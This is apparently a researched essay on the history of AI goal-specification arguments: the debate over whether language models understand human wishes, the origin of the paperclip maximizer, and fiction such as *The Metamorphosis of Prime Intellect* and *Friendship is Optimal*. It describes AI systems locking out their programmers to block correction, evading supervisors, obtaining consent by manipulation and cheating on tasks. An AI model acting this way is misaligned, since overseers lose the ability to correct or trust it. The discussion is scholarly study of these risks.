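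Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of. The hard part, he said, was shaping what it preferred. In the comments, Barnett objected that he had said the same. One commenter tried to summarize the remaining disagreement. Yudkowsky's side thought human values were a small target, so a machine was unlikely to end up caring about them by accident. Barnett's side thought a builder could now specify that target with a very short instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate.

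Somebody then objected that "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers is a short instruction too, and nobody thinks a telephone solves the problem. This is a good objection, because human judgement was always available and the difficulty was getting a machine to act on it. But a language model, unlike a person on the phone, can answer millions of questions while another system is in training. Another commenter mentioned that language could also be used to make a system think out loud in text that people can read.

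Others asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't have them. One commenter believed that language models did care about people's preferences, but not *robustly*. For its care to be robust, the commenter thought, a powerful AI would have to care about nothing that conflicted with those preferences, apply its values correctly in new situations, and keep to them when it searched much harder for ways to reach its goals. The commenter would be more optimistic if developers could build models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules, without relying on filters for inputs or outputs.

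### Checking both accounts against the older posts

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the wishes essay. He complained that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting human values, and he pointed out that the essay's example isn't an AI. The essay's point was that human values are complex, which matters because the more complex they are, the more a builder has to get a superintelligence to want.

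The 2007 wording supports him on prediction. The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't understand anything, and the essay treats a genie as safe only if it *shares* the wisher's values, which is more than knowing them. In 2008 he told Shane Legg that a machine would learn what people believed to be right. MIRI's technical agenda of 2017, which Barnett quotes, states that working out the intended goals is not enough. It compares the machine to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and keep using contraceptives.

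The remark that the example isn't an AI is accurate but a little misleading. When a reader objected in 2007 that engineers would refine such a device before anyone used it, Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough pump could wish for more powerful pumps. Trial and error would then fail, because the device would have gone from weaker than its user to stronger. He made the same argument about self-improving AI, and readers naturally applied the whole essay to AI.

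The older texts also support Barnett on specification. The essay finds fault with the wish itself: "You failed to ask for what you really wanted." The agenda calls writing out the operators' full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. But the same passage suggests that a machine could learn values from training data, much as programs learn to recognise cats. MIRI had therefore called the task hard without ruling out learning from data, the method that later made so much progress on it.

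Members of the community were wrong about when AI would master language. In 2010, when a commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Bensinger later conceded that neither the commenter nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at general science.

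Language models affect Bensinger's essay more than Yudkowsky's. Bensinger's 2013 argument depends on a seed AI too simple to understand its builders, who therefore have to describe friendliness in code. But language models learned English long before they were powerful enough to be uncontrollable, so builders can use that understanding while they train later systems. They still have to turn it into a goal, but they can now get some help from the machine.

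### How much has to go into the goal

The argument resumed in the comments under Yudkowsky's note, where one participant explained why complexity might matter. Human values are complicated, the participant reasoned, and a complicated goal is unlikely to arise by chance. Since builders don't know how to steer a machine towards particular values, a machine is unlikely to have human ones.

Someone replied that complexity does almost no work in this argument. Suppose it takes N bits to describe a goal, and training in effect picks a string of N bits at random. The chance of getting the intended goal is:

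P = 1 / 2<sup>N</sup>

For a very simple goal of 20 bits, that is about one in a million. For a goal of 100 bits, the bottom of the range Yudkowsky had once guessed for human values, it is about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Builders with no control would fail either way. Complexity becomes important when they have some control but not enough. If they can fix k of the bits and leave the rest to chance, then:

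P = 1 / 2<sup>N − k</sup>

Builders who can fix 20 bits will get the 20-bit goal every time, but the 100-bit goal only about once in 10<sup>24</sup> attempts.

In these terms, Barnett was proposing to make N small. The builders would only have to give the machine a reference to something that could already report human values, instead of the full set of values. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist as some physical thing. If that thing is a person pressing a button, he said, a machine that investigates what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett thought the supervisors could stay in control, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing it and people could use programs with no aims of their own to help check and monitor the machine.

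By this point Barnett and Yudkowsky were arguing about supervision rather than whether the machine would understand what was meant. Barnett was relying on supervision that would keep working as the machine grew more capable, and Yudkowsky expected the machine to get around it.

### From understanding a request to acting on it

Current models have settled a good deal of the original dispute. They interpret ordinary requests well, including what the speaker leaves out, and the test of Gemini with Asimov's laws suggested the same. A commenter called cubefox had already concluded that the wishes essay "has not aged well", because models trained to follow instructions both understood what people wanted and did it.

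Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong writer, replied with a counterexample. He had asked ChatGPT for an unrhymed poem every week for about a year, and it had almost always written one that rhymed. It could explain what rhyme was, and when he complained, it could correctly identify the rhyming words, but then it produced more of them. An older, much weaker model that lacked ChatGPT's training on human ratings wrote unrhymed verse easily. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to rhyme when asked not to. The example is trivial and concerns models that OpenAI has long since replaced, but it shows a system failing to act on knowledge it had demonstrated.

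In January 2025 a LessWrong post asked whether language models had solved the problem in the wishes essay. One commenter argued that they had not. If answering questions about human wishes were enough, any human would be a solution, and people understand their own wishes too poorly for their answers to be a safe target. The commenter agreed that a model avoids the problem when it solves a task the way a person would, but only while people use it that way. Developers were already training models to reason at length towards correct answers and connecting them into larger systems.

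One commenter imagined many copies of a model working like a large organisation. One department must put out a fire and doesn't know that a grandmother is in the house, so it collapses the building to smother the flames. This could happen even if every copy understood that people want grandmothers rescued. People also want AI to solve problems too hard for them, for which there may be no human method to imitate. Agents built on current models already do long tasks with little supervision, and some still cheat on work they plainly understand.

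## Arbitrary goals: where the paperclip maximizer came from

The machine Jiro described, which kills people because somebody told it to make paperclips, was already a stock example. A paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. People have drawn two different lessons from it and still dispute who invented it and which lesson the inventor intended.

In the better-known version of the story, a manufacturer tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it uses up the Earth because nobody set a limit. In the other version, the builders want something sensible but can't control what goal the machine acquires, and it ends up with one that looks random to them. Molecules shaped like paperclips happen to satisfy that goal best. Researchers call a badly chosen goal a failure of *outer alignment*, and a machine that acquires some goal other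 than the chosen one a failure of *inner alignment*. Better instructions might prevent the first failure, but they wouldn't prevent the second, because the instructions never become the machine's goal.

The molecules are tiny because when a goal gives one point for every object of a certain shape, whatever its size, smaller objects earn more points from the same matter. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> grams, enough for 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> paperclips of one gram each, or 6 × 10<sup>47</sup> objects of 10<sup>−20</sup> grams each. The size doesn't affect the lesson, since a universe full of unwanted giant clocks would be no better.

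### The idea before the paperclips

Nick Bostrom seems to have accepted the underlying idea before Yudkowsky did. In December 1998, a member of the Extropians list wanted to ensure that superintelligent machines would be kind to humans and let them copy their minds into computers. Yudkowsky replied that ensuring this would be "every bit as immoral as torturing little children to death". He hoped that a well-built machine would find the correct morality by logic. Bostrom told him that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", and mentioned very intelligent humans who are also very wicked.

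Another member, Eric Watt Forste, suggested that people would have little to fear from a sufficiently ambitious superintelligence, because it would be bored by anything less than many different projects at once. Someone replied with the example of a machine whose goals are best served by more computing capacity. It might turn everything available into computers and wipe out humanity "as a trivial side effect". This example already had the main elements of the paperclip maximizer story.

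### Two texts from 2003

By 2003 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. On 11 March he told the Extropians that he would be less disturbed if he thought hostile AIs would have any of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". This is the earliest known use of the example. Yudkowsky didn't explain in that sentence how the machine got its goal, so it doesn't support either lesson over the other. But he did write about manufacturing paperclips, not molecules that resemble them.

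*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper presented that summer at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, uses paperclips as an example twice. It argues that superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from every earlier technology. One difference is that such a mind need not have human motives. Its only goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In this passage, Bostrom claims only that such a machine is possible.

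Later in the paper, Bostrom imagines that well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". The machine then turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". This passage only partly fits the foolish-goal version of the story, though people often treat it as the source. A well-meaning team presumably didn't want a universe of paperclips, and Bostrom doesn't say whether the team wrote down the wrong goal or lost control of a good one. The factories do suggest a foolish order, as does his warning a few lines later to be careful what we wish for.

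The rest of the paper is more hopeful than its most famous example. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could help its makers work out "the real intention of our request", which would reduce the danger of bad wording. They would still have to choose its top goal, and he recommended friendliness, with benefits shared by at least all humans. Like Hibbard, he expected a machine that began friendly to protect that goal. He concluded that people should build superintelligence with great care but "as soon as possible", partly because it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons.

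### Would the machine see that its goal was stupid?

In February 2004, Yudkowsky used the paperclip machine on SL4 as a simple case of a mind whose goal never changes. Keith Henson objected that the machine might start thinking about what paperclips are for. It might switch from metal to plastic, then to report covers, which do the job better, and finally give up holding papers together and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" In Henson's scenario, paperclips are a means of keeping papers tidy, but a paperclip maximizer has no purpose beyond making paperclips, so it has no use for a better way of storing documents.

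A commenter on Overcoming Bias took the objection further. An AI would realize that its goal was arbitrary, the commenter argued, and that it could replace paperclips with anything else. The usual answer is the one that Yudkowsky gave Hibbard, that the machine has no standard except its current goal. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines that standard as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. If t<sub>i</sub> is the lifetime of paperclip i, the machine's utility is:

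U = t<sub>1</sub> + t<sub>2</sub> + t<sub>3</sub> + …

Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make 10<sup>12</sup> paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only a million if it adopts human welfare as its goal instead. If each paperclip lasts 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years, keeping the goal scores 10<sup>21</sup> paperclip-seconds and changing it scores 10<sup>15</sup>, so the machine keeps its goal.

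One LessWrong commenter compared this to a two-line program in which each line sends the computer to the other. It will never notice that it is "stupid" and stop. The comparison is a little unfair to the objectors, because they had in mind a machine that can examine itself, and a loop can't.

Yudkowsky made a better argument in a podcast with the writer Sam Harris, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He imagined a visitor from another dimension offering humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would make enormous numbers of them, and would also grow food, do research and defend themselves so that they could keep making more. The same planning works whether the planner wants the payment or the paperclips, so a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as competent. This is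 the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a mind of any intelligence can pursue almost any goal. Yudkowsky credits the name to Bostrom.

The argument shows that such a machine is possible, not that real machines will resemble it. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky accepted that some minds, such as human ones, change what they value as they become smarter. Bostrom limited his argument about stable goals to a machine with a clearly identified top goal, and doubted that humans have one. Someone working on an AI project wrote on LessWrong that a superintelligence with a compulsion to make paperclips would probably put the compulsion on hold while it developed mining and space travel. That seems plausible for a mind with several competing drives, but a paperclip maximizer by definition has only one.

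### Why paperclips

According to an older version of LessWrong's wiki page *Paperclip maximizer*, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips involve little danger or emotion, unlike winning wars or curing cancer. Readers could blame the weapons if the machine made weapons, or might think some losses were worth it if the machine cured cancer. With paperclips, the disaster comes only from how far the machine takes its goal.

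Yudkowsky gave Harris another reason for choosing paperclips. He remembered answering someone who thought people had no right to constrain minds smarter than themselves, because whatever those minds created would be worthwhile, so he wanted an object that would seem pointless even to a very open-minded observer. One LessWrong commenter thought the choice was biased, calling paperclips "a sort of anti-art item" and arguing that a machine devoted to music would be more tolerable and more likely to exist. The commenter may be right, but one example of a worthless goal is enough to answer the claim that anything a smarter mind makes must be good.

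Paperclips were also funny and easy to remember. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* lists posts such as *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), *Extraterrestrial paperclip maximizers* (2010) and *Ethical dilemmas for paperclip maximizers* (2011). In 2017 one member wrote about a Halloween costume. An account called Clippy, after the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, role-played a modest paperclip maximizer in discussions. In the comments on *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, one user insisted on taking Clippy seriously, and another explained that it was "a gimmick poster on the Internet". Worldbuilding users were citing the paperclip maximizer by 2014, and it also appeared in books and the press.

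As the phrase spread, it became vaguer, and "paperclipper" came to mean any machine that fills the universe with something worthless. One LessWrong commenter asked whether a cockroach was a paperclipper, since it behaves as though it wanted to fill the universe with its DNA. The commenter also asked how closely a machine's goals had to match human wishes before the word no longer applied.

The choice of object also made the example easy to misread. People know that factories make paperclips because somebody orders them, so they tend to add a factory and an order to the story. In the cockroach thread, a sceptic imagined "a paperclip manufacturer with an ambitious IT department" and asked why the government wouldn't step in. Someone defended this scenario by saying that many businesses already do terrible harm to outsiders. They accepted the factory when they could have replied that nobody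 needed to order paperclips at all.

### From paperclips to squiggles

In MIRI's 2018 transcript, Yudkowsky said that retelling had distorted the example. He had been worried about "a randomly rolled utility function" that the builders didn't choose and that happened to favour a tiny molecular shape. He said people at Google were not "dumb enough to build an AI and tell it to make paperclips".

Yudkowsky complained again on Twitter in October 2022, which confused people who had learned the other version. In *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* (No77e, 2023), the poster began to "question my own sanity", because popular introductions to AI risk used the reading that Yudkowsky called false. A reader wondered why Yudkowsky hadn't complained much earlier. Another suggested that the familiar version, in which the maximizer is another literal genie, was still useful as a warning that a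 machine which does exactly what you say needs extremely precise instructions.

The older posts don't settle what Yudkowsky originally meant. In his 2004 reply to Henson, he remarked in passing that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", as though a person might build one on purpose. In May 2003, two months after the first paperclip post, he had warned Hibbard about builders who aim at human happiness and get microscopic mannequins. So he was already worried about results that no builder intended, but the surviving posts from 2003 don't use paperclips to explain the worry.

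LessWrong's editors adopted his account. A copy of the wiki text, *paperclip maximizer* (2022), still credits Bostrom with the first description. By 5 April 2023, the page was called "Squiggle Maximizer" and described a machine whose goal was paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles. Squiggles don't suggest a factory, so the new name makes the old misreading less likely, but they are also harder to picture. The edits were incomplete, since the renamed page introduces a machine that collects squiggles and then measures its success in paperclips in the next paragraph.

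The edit history on LessWrong shows that editors first credited the paperclip maximizer to Bostrom, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. Editors also added a historical note saying that inner alignment failure was the "originally intended lesson", and later changed it to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this. The later wording is more accurate because the evidence is his own later testimony.

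One commenter called the framing of the edits "terrible". The commenter accepted that the paperclip maximizer could mislead people who wanted to teach the squiggle lesson, but considered the two separate and useful ideas. In the commenter's view, the editors had retagged old posts and removed a real concept from the record because of a claim about its origin. This is a good objection because, even if Yudkowsky remembers his intention correctly, many people who wrote about paperclip maximizers meant a machine with a foolish goal, and a new label misdescribes their posts.

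### Who thought of it first

Yudkowsky claimed priority cautiously, telling Harris, "As far as I know, it's me," then adding, "It could still be Bostrom." His March 2003 post came more than four months before Bostrom's conference, which ran from 28 July to 2 August. But Bostrom must have written the paper before the conference, and nobody has established when. His website gives only the year and the volume of proceedings. The paper cites a work by Yudkowsky that it dates to 2003, so Bostrom was probably still editing the references that year, but the example could be older. He sometimes kept drafts for a long time. In a message that Michael Wilson replied to on SL4 in October 2004, Bostrom said he had finally finished an essay that had been half-written since 2001.

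Yudkowsky remembers an earlier message about losing control of an AI's goal and ending up with tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but no one is known to have done so. A LessWrong commenter had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, search the archives, and it reported no mention of paperclips before March 2003. This is weak evidence that no earlier message exists, because the Extropians archive has gaps and the search missed at least one known exchange. It dated SL4's first discussion of paperclips to June 2004, four months after the exchange with Henson.

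One of the two men probably got the paperclip example from the other, perhaps in conversation, but the surviving texts don't show who had it first. They had argued on the same mailing list for years, and Bostrom's paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works, though neither for the paperclips. Claude suggested in its report that they might have invented the example independently, because they used it to make different points, but that seems less likely. A draft of Bostrom's paper from before 11 March 2003 would strengthen his claim. The missing message would support Yudkowsky's account of the original meaning if it reads as he remembers.

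## Online fiction as a way of testing goals

The paperclip maximizer takes two sentences to describe, but that description leaves out nearly every step between the order and the disaster. Some writers filled in those steps in long stories and posted them online. Such a story works much like a trial run of a program. The author chooses a goal, gives a machine enough power to carry it out, and follows what it does next. Readers then check whether each step follows from the goal and argue about whether they would want to live in the resulting world.

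Writers were using fiction to test goals before the internet existed. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots arrive with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over driving, cooking and anything else that might hurt somebody, and they operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy. Tropedia, a fan wiki about plot devices, says the story was written as an answer to Asimov's laws, to show that the meaning of "harm" can stretch without limit.

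### *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel Roger Williams wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002, a computer bound by Asimov's laws learns to rearrange matter. Its programmer, Lawrence, has built the laws in so deeply that removing them would mean starting again. When he realises how powerful the machine has become, he tries to add limits. It accepts a rule against altering people without their permission and another against reading their minds, but it rejects a ban on manipulating their surroundings without permission because it is already doing so. It has found Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old woman whose heart has stopped, in a nearby hospital, and the First Law forbids it to let her die.

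In Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a superintelligent machine restarts a woman's heart, then removes an overdose of morphine and her tumours. It can't work out what else is wrong while keeping her alive, so it builds itself more processors and reads a medical encyclopaedia, from which it learns that old age will kill everyone else too. By then it has also neutralized the world's nuclear weapons, having seen no good reason to keep them. Finally, it moves all of humanity into a simulated world where nobody can die and people get nearly anything they ask for. Williams's jacket copy attributes the mistake of Lawrence, the machine's creator, to not realizing "how much harm his super-intelligent creation could perceive".

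Almost six hundred years later, Williams has Lawrence explain to Caroline how the machine decides. For each law it calculates a fraction, called an action potential:

A = harm if it acts / harm if it does not act

The machine has to act when A, the expected human deaths from acting divided by those from not acting, falls below 1. Lawrence's definition of "human" left out aliens, and the machine has frozen some four hundred inhabited worlds because their people might one day threaten humanity. To use invented figures, if there is one chance in a billion that the aliens would ever kill ten billion humans, leaving them alone leads to ten expected human deaths. Freezing them leads to none, so A is 0/10 = 0. Because alien deaths don't count, A is 0 for any risk above zero.

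Lawrence can't correct the definition because the machine locked him out of its program on the night it saved Caroline, and it still judges that letting him in is slightly more dangerous than keeping him out. A law meant to protect people therefore also prevents its own correction, which is a more specific worry than most of the complaints about Asimov's wording.

The definition of "human" has also blurred. People in the simulation turn themselves into animals or give up bodies altogether, so the machine now counts a mind as human if it began in a human body and keeps giving the machine things to do. Caroline points out that this is circular. The hardest cases are people who have asked the machine to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres and have done nothing else since. Lawrence's ban on mind-reading doesn't prevent this, because the user tells the machine which neuron to touch and the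 machine never has to work out what the neuron does.

Caroline wants the old world back and cites these people as her argument for it. Lawrence's screen shows the action potential for undoing everything the machine has done.

| What happens | Action potential |
|---|---|
| Before she speaks | 4.6 |
| Caroline says she has not been human since the simulation began | 3.8 |
| She says others might recover, but the pleasure addicts are probably lost | 3.2 |
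| She says nobody comes back from that state, and the machine must help more people into it | 2.8 |
| She says that, given enough time, everyone will end up there | 1.4 |
| She concludes that the machine has caused more deaths than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence agrees with her | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks for his own pleasure centres to be stimulated | 0.999 |

The law now requires a reversal, but there are no longer enough resources to carry it out, and the machine breaks down. Caroline and Lawrence wake up in an empty world, apparently mortal again.

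Readers disagreed about whether the laws had failed or Lawrence had. loucura!'s Slashdot review, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (February 2003), gave the novel eight out of ten and drew 318 comments. One commenter thought the Zeroth Law offered "an easy out", since a machine serving humanity as a whole could control a great deal without preventing death. Another thought the novel was already about the Zeroth Law. Adding that law might well make things worse, because a machine that permits death for humanity's benefit has to decide how much death is beneficial. A blogger's review, *The metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2005), placed the book in Asimov's tradition of following the laws to their consequences.

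Williams, in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, blamed both the laws and Lawrence. He had since read the people who were planning for superintelligence, and he used their terms. He wrote that the laws don't separate short-term tasks from the machine's overall purpose, and that they frame everything around what people want at the moment. That might be enough for a machine that only has to hold a conversation, but not for one with godlike power. He also thought Lawrence was to blame for letting the machine run when he could have stopped it.

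Williams left open whether the ending is a happy one. The machine may have broken. Or the empty world may be part of the simulation. In that case, the machine has learned that people's requests are a poor guide to what they need, and it is correcting the problem by giving them something to struggle for, though nobody agreed to this.

### "Failed Utopia #4-2"

Yudkowsky's short story appeared on Overcoming Bias in January 2009. A married man, Stephen Grass, wakes up in a healthier body, in a stone cell with a beautiful woman he has never met. A wizened figure tells him that it is a superintelligence and its programmer asked it to maximize human happiness subject to a list of 107 precautions. It concluded that men and women make one another only somewhat happy, so it moved the men to Mars and the women to Venus, made both planets habitable, and created an ideal companion for each person.

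In Yudkowsky's story "Failed Utopia #4-2", no precaution on the machine's list forbids separating families. The machine can predict every objection the protagonist, Stephen, will make, and it knows how people would have wanted it programmed, but nobody programmed it to care. The machine makes the same argument as Bensinger's essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", which appeared more than four years after the story.

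One precaution does work as intended. The machine has to shut down once 90 per cent of humanity has asked for its death, and by the end of the conversation 89.8 per cent have done so. It disappears soon afterwards, but the men remain on Mars. The programmer had provided a way to stop the machine but no way to undo what it had done, a difference that a slogan about careless wishes would not have brought out.

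Several readers thought the result sounded rather good. One commenter said that, if forced to choose between this world and leaving things as they were, they would probably take the failed utopia, since it might still be better than the future people could otherwise expect. This is a reasonable reading, because nobody in the story is ill or in danger, and the machine has delivered most of what its programmer asked for. Whether the outcome counts as a disaster depends on how much weight a reader gives to the marriages and to the fact that nobody had a say.

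Another commenter found the story sexist. Even a five-year-old, they wrote, would ask about "my friends who are girls", yet neither the machine nor Stephen mentions female colleagues or friends, as if women mattered only as partners. A defender answered that the machine is meant to be wrong, as the title makes clear. That may explain why the machine overlooks friendship, but not why Stephen doesn't mention his friends either. A reader can't always tell whether the author deliberately left something out of the machine's goal or didn't think of it.

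Others tried to write a better wish. One asked for a future that their present self, fully informed about the result, would not regret having wished for. Someone replied that a genie could grant this by removing the wisher's capacity for regret, and someone else said that squashing the wisher would be easier. A later commenter defended the wording because the present wisher, told about either outcome, would object to it. That seems correct, and it makes this one of the sturdier wishes proposed online. Another reader noticed that it leaves out everyone except the wisher.

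### "Friendship is Optimal"

The third story began as fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Its author, writing as Iceman, asked LessWrong members to criticize a draft before publishing it on the fan site FIMFiction in November 2012. In the story, a games studio makes an official *My Little Pony* online game run by an AI that plays the ruler, Princess Celestia. Readers call the AI CelestAI. Hanna, the head of the studio, gives it the goal of satisfying human values through friendship and ponies, and forbids it to upload people or alter their minds without their consent.

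CelestAI does this well, learning what each player cares about and building a life around it, with friends to match. Then it offers to copy players into the game permanently, as ponies. As more people accept, the world outside empties and decays, so those who refused have less and less reason to stay. CelestAI eventually turns the Earth into computing hardware and goes on to other planets. It also uses alien life as raw material when the aliens don't fit its definition of a human.

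Most of the goal is sound. Satisfying people's values is a wider aim than making them happy, which was the target Hibbard first proposed, and it lets people have sadness or hard work if they value those things. The ponies are in the goal only because the studio was making a game about a toy company's ponies, and they do less harm to the players than one might expect. Suppose somebody rates their present life at 50 out of 100, the best life a machine could give them at 95, and the best such life as a pony at 90. CelestAI gives them the pony life, which is 5 points below the best possible but still far better than the life they had. A reader who looks only at the players will therefore see something close to paradise, even though the aliens, whose values never enter the calculation, lose everything.

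The consent rule stops CelestAI from forcing anyone, but a clever machine can plan to obtain a "yes", just as it could plan to obtain the password suggested for the Outcome Pump. CelestAI can also wait until the alternatives have become worse. Extropians had argued about uploading people without consent in April 2002. Lee Corbin thought everybody would be better off uploaded, and hoped a superintelligence would be considerate enough to do it without being asked. Yudkowsky answered that uploading people without consent instead of exterminating them would be "friendly, but not Friendly". He put in the same class a machine that kept 99 per cent of the universe for itself and helped the humans living in the rest. Hanna's rule technically meets his objection to uploading without consent, because CelestAI has to get a "yes" first.

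Some readers said they would accept CelestAI's offer, and others took the story as horror. *my favorite depiction of utopia* lists both this story and "Failed Utopia #4-2" among worlds that are "utopian (or utopia-adjacent)". The LessWrong essay *varieties of doom* presents the dark reading as probably right. In that reading, everything an uploaded person meets is CelestAI in disguise, and the person has become "a wisp in the mind of God".

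The two camps mostly agree about what happens in the story, but disagree about whether a copied mind is the same person and whether friends a machine designed to suit you are really friends. The ponies' contentment can't settle either question, because CelestAI would make them content in any case. Other fans later wrote many stories with the same rules, which at least tested the goal on characters Iceman had not chosen.

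### Names for the failures

TV Tropes, a wiki that fans started in 2004, catalogues recurring plot devices and gives each one a memorable name. Its Literal Genie and Jackass Genie correspond to the literal and malicious genies of the wish debates. A Three Laws-Compliant robot follows Asimov's rules or something like them. In a Zeroth Law Rebellion, a machine concludes that its duty to protect people requires it to overrule them. The site's page on the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* lists several such tropes, including Lotus-Eater Machine, for a pleasant illusion that holds people captive, and Logic Bomb, for a paradox that crashes a computer.

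Commenters in the 2003 Slashdot discussion had no common reference to argue from. After one person brought up the Zeroth Law, others had to post Asimov's laws and debate which of his robots had known about it. A long run of comments dealt only with what "singularity" meant, and one commenter complained that the review used the word as if everyone knew it. A few years later, a poster on any site could link to a named entry and start from there.

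Each entry also collects cases, and some of them are good tests of a goal. The examples in Tropedia, which reuses much of the older wiki's text, include an Asimov story about two robots that must obey the people most worthy of obedience and decide that they themselves are the worthiest. Asimov also suggested that a robot warship with no crew could obey the First Law and still destroy crewed ships, because it would assume that other ships had no crew either. In *The Naked Sun*, a murderer gives robots orders that seem harmless to them but together kill someone. Even a perfect definition of "harm" would not prevent the last two failures, because the robots don't know the relevant facts.

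Trope names group stories by plot, not by cause. The list of Three Laws-Compliant machines includes the reprogrammed killer of *Terminator 2*, who spares people because a boy orders him to, and even compares the golems of Jewish legend to such machines. Caroline defeats Prime Intellect by changing its estimate of how many people it has harmed, but someone who knew only the label "Logic Bomb" would expect a riddle and miss what is interesting about the scene. It was easy to show that a proposal resembled a known trope, but harder to show that it would fail for the same reason.

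### Fictional evidence

In an October 2007 essay on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky had already made the main objection to arguing from stories. He complained that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, people cited *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots as though those events had happened. He called this generalizing from fictional evidence. An author picks an ending to suit the story, so the ending isn't evidence of what would happen in reality. Vivid scenes can still shift people's expectations, even when they know the scenes are invented. His phrase became a standard rebuke on LessWrong, and it applies to the story he published fifteen months later as much as to Hollywood films.

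*Prime Intellect* is least convincing as evidence of how people would respond to immortality. Williams's immortals are bored and desperate, while *Review of Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2014) points out that Greg Egan's build whole societies that find meaning without death. Because the two writers reach opposite conclusions from the same premise, readers can't learn from either what real people would do. Williams had a better argument outside the novel. He had watched expert card counters in casinos who could barely hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour, and he concluded that people enjoy becoming able to do something more than being able to do it. That is evidence about real people, though only about a few gamblers and over a much shorter time than eternity.

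Other parts of the novel are more convincing, and changing the author's choices one at a time helps to identify them. Caroline's overdose happens because a nurse has been stealing her drugs, but, as Lawrence remarks, any other dying patient would have set off the same chain of events. The faster-than-light chips could be any invention that gives the machine enormous power. The same events would not follow, however, without the machine's duty to prevent harm and the fact that everybody eventually dies. A reader can follow that reasoning without trusting Williams's judgement about people. Caroline's victory is less convincing, because it requires the machine to revise its idea of a human being when somebody announces that she is no longer one.

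The check can also show that a story tests a machine nobody intends to build. In the discussion of "Failed Utopia #4-2", a commenter imagined a "squish djinn", which sincerely concludes that a wisher has asked to be squashed. The commenter made the familiar point that an AI able to understand speech would also understand what the speaker meant, so the example was a fair warning only to people who wanted to write one command directly into a machine's code.

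Williams's story "Passages in the Void" is a counterexample to his own novel. Its machines are as helpful and friendly as anyone could ask, but the universe limits what they can know and control, and humanity dies out because of a mistake. Williams thought a real superintelligence would probably be closer to those machines than to Prime Intellect, so its makers should give it rules for managing risk as well as a good goal.

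## What users of a Q&A site proposed: one large thread counted

In December 2014, a user of Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, a site where writers can get help with their stories, asked how humans could control an AI that could out-think any of them. The question, *The Challenge of Controlling a Powerful AI*, drew 27 answers. Their scores give some idea of which proposals readers liked, information the mailing lists never provided.

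The asker began with Deep Blue and Watson and reasoned that if abilities kept growing, even at a steady rate, somebody would eventually build a general-purpose machine that could improve itself. They ruled out in advance locking the machine in a bunker with no internet access and letting it answer only yes or no, because they doubted that this would last when its owners would have strong reasons to use it for more.

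In an edit, the asker added that they were not assuming an evil machine. They worried that nobody can foresee the long-term consequences of "any set of built-in motivation and/or goals". They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year, on how easily a harmless-sounding goal could wipe out humanity. The edit suggests that some early readers had pictured a malicious machine.

### The scores

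The table lists five answers that took a position on what goals the machine should have, with their scores in November 2024. A score is upvotes minus downvotes. The table omits the answers about confining the machine, which are counted among the 27.

| What the answer says about goals | Score | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can control the machine once it is running, so its goals must be right beforehand | 86 | Which goals are right |
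| Raise it well | 45 | Why the upbringing would take |
| Teach it ethics | 14 | Why it would act on the lessons |
| Hard-code weights on its wants | 4 | Which wants, and how much each should weigh |
| Asimov settled the matter | 3 | What "harm" and "human" mean |

The most popular answer gives a deadline for setting the AI's goal without specifying the goal, so people who disagreed completely about the right goal could all vote for it. Bensinger had argued for much the same deadline a year earlier, writing that builders fix the goal while the machine is still too simple to understand them.

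The two proposals that a programmer could have started coding, weights and Asimov's laws, had a combined score of seven. The scores are too rough to show that readers had learned to distrust coded goals. One person can vote for several answers, so the scores of 86 and 45 may include votes from many of the same people.

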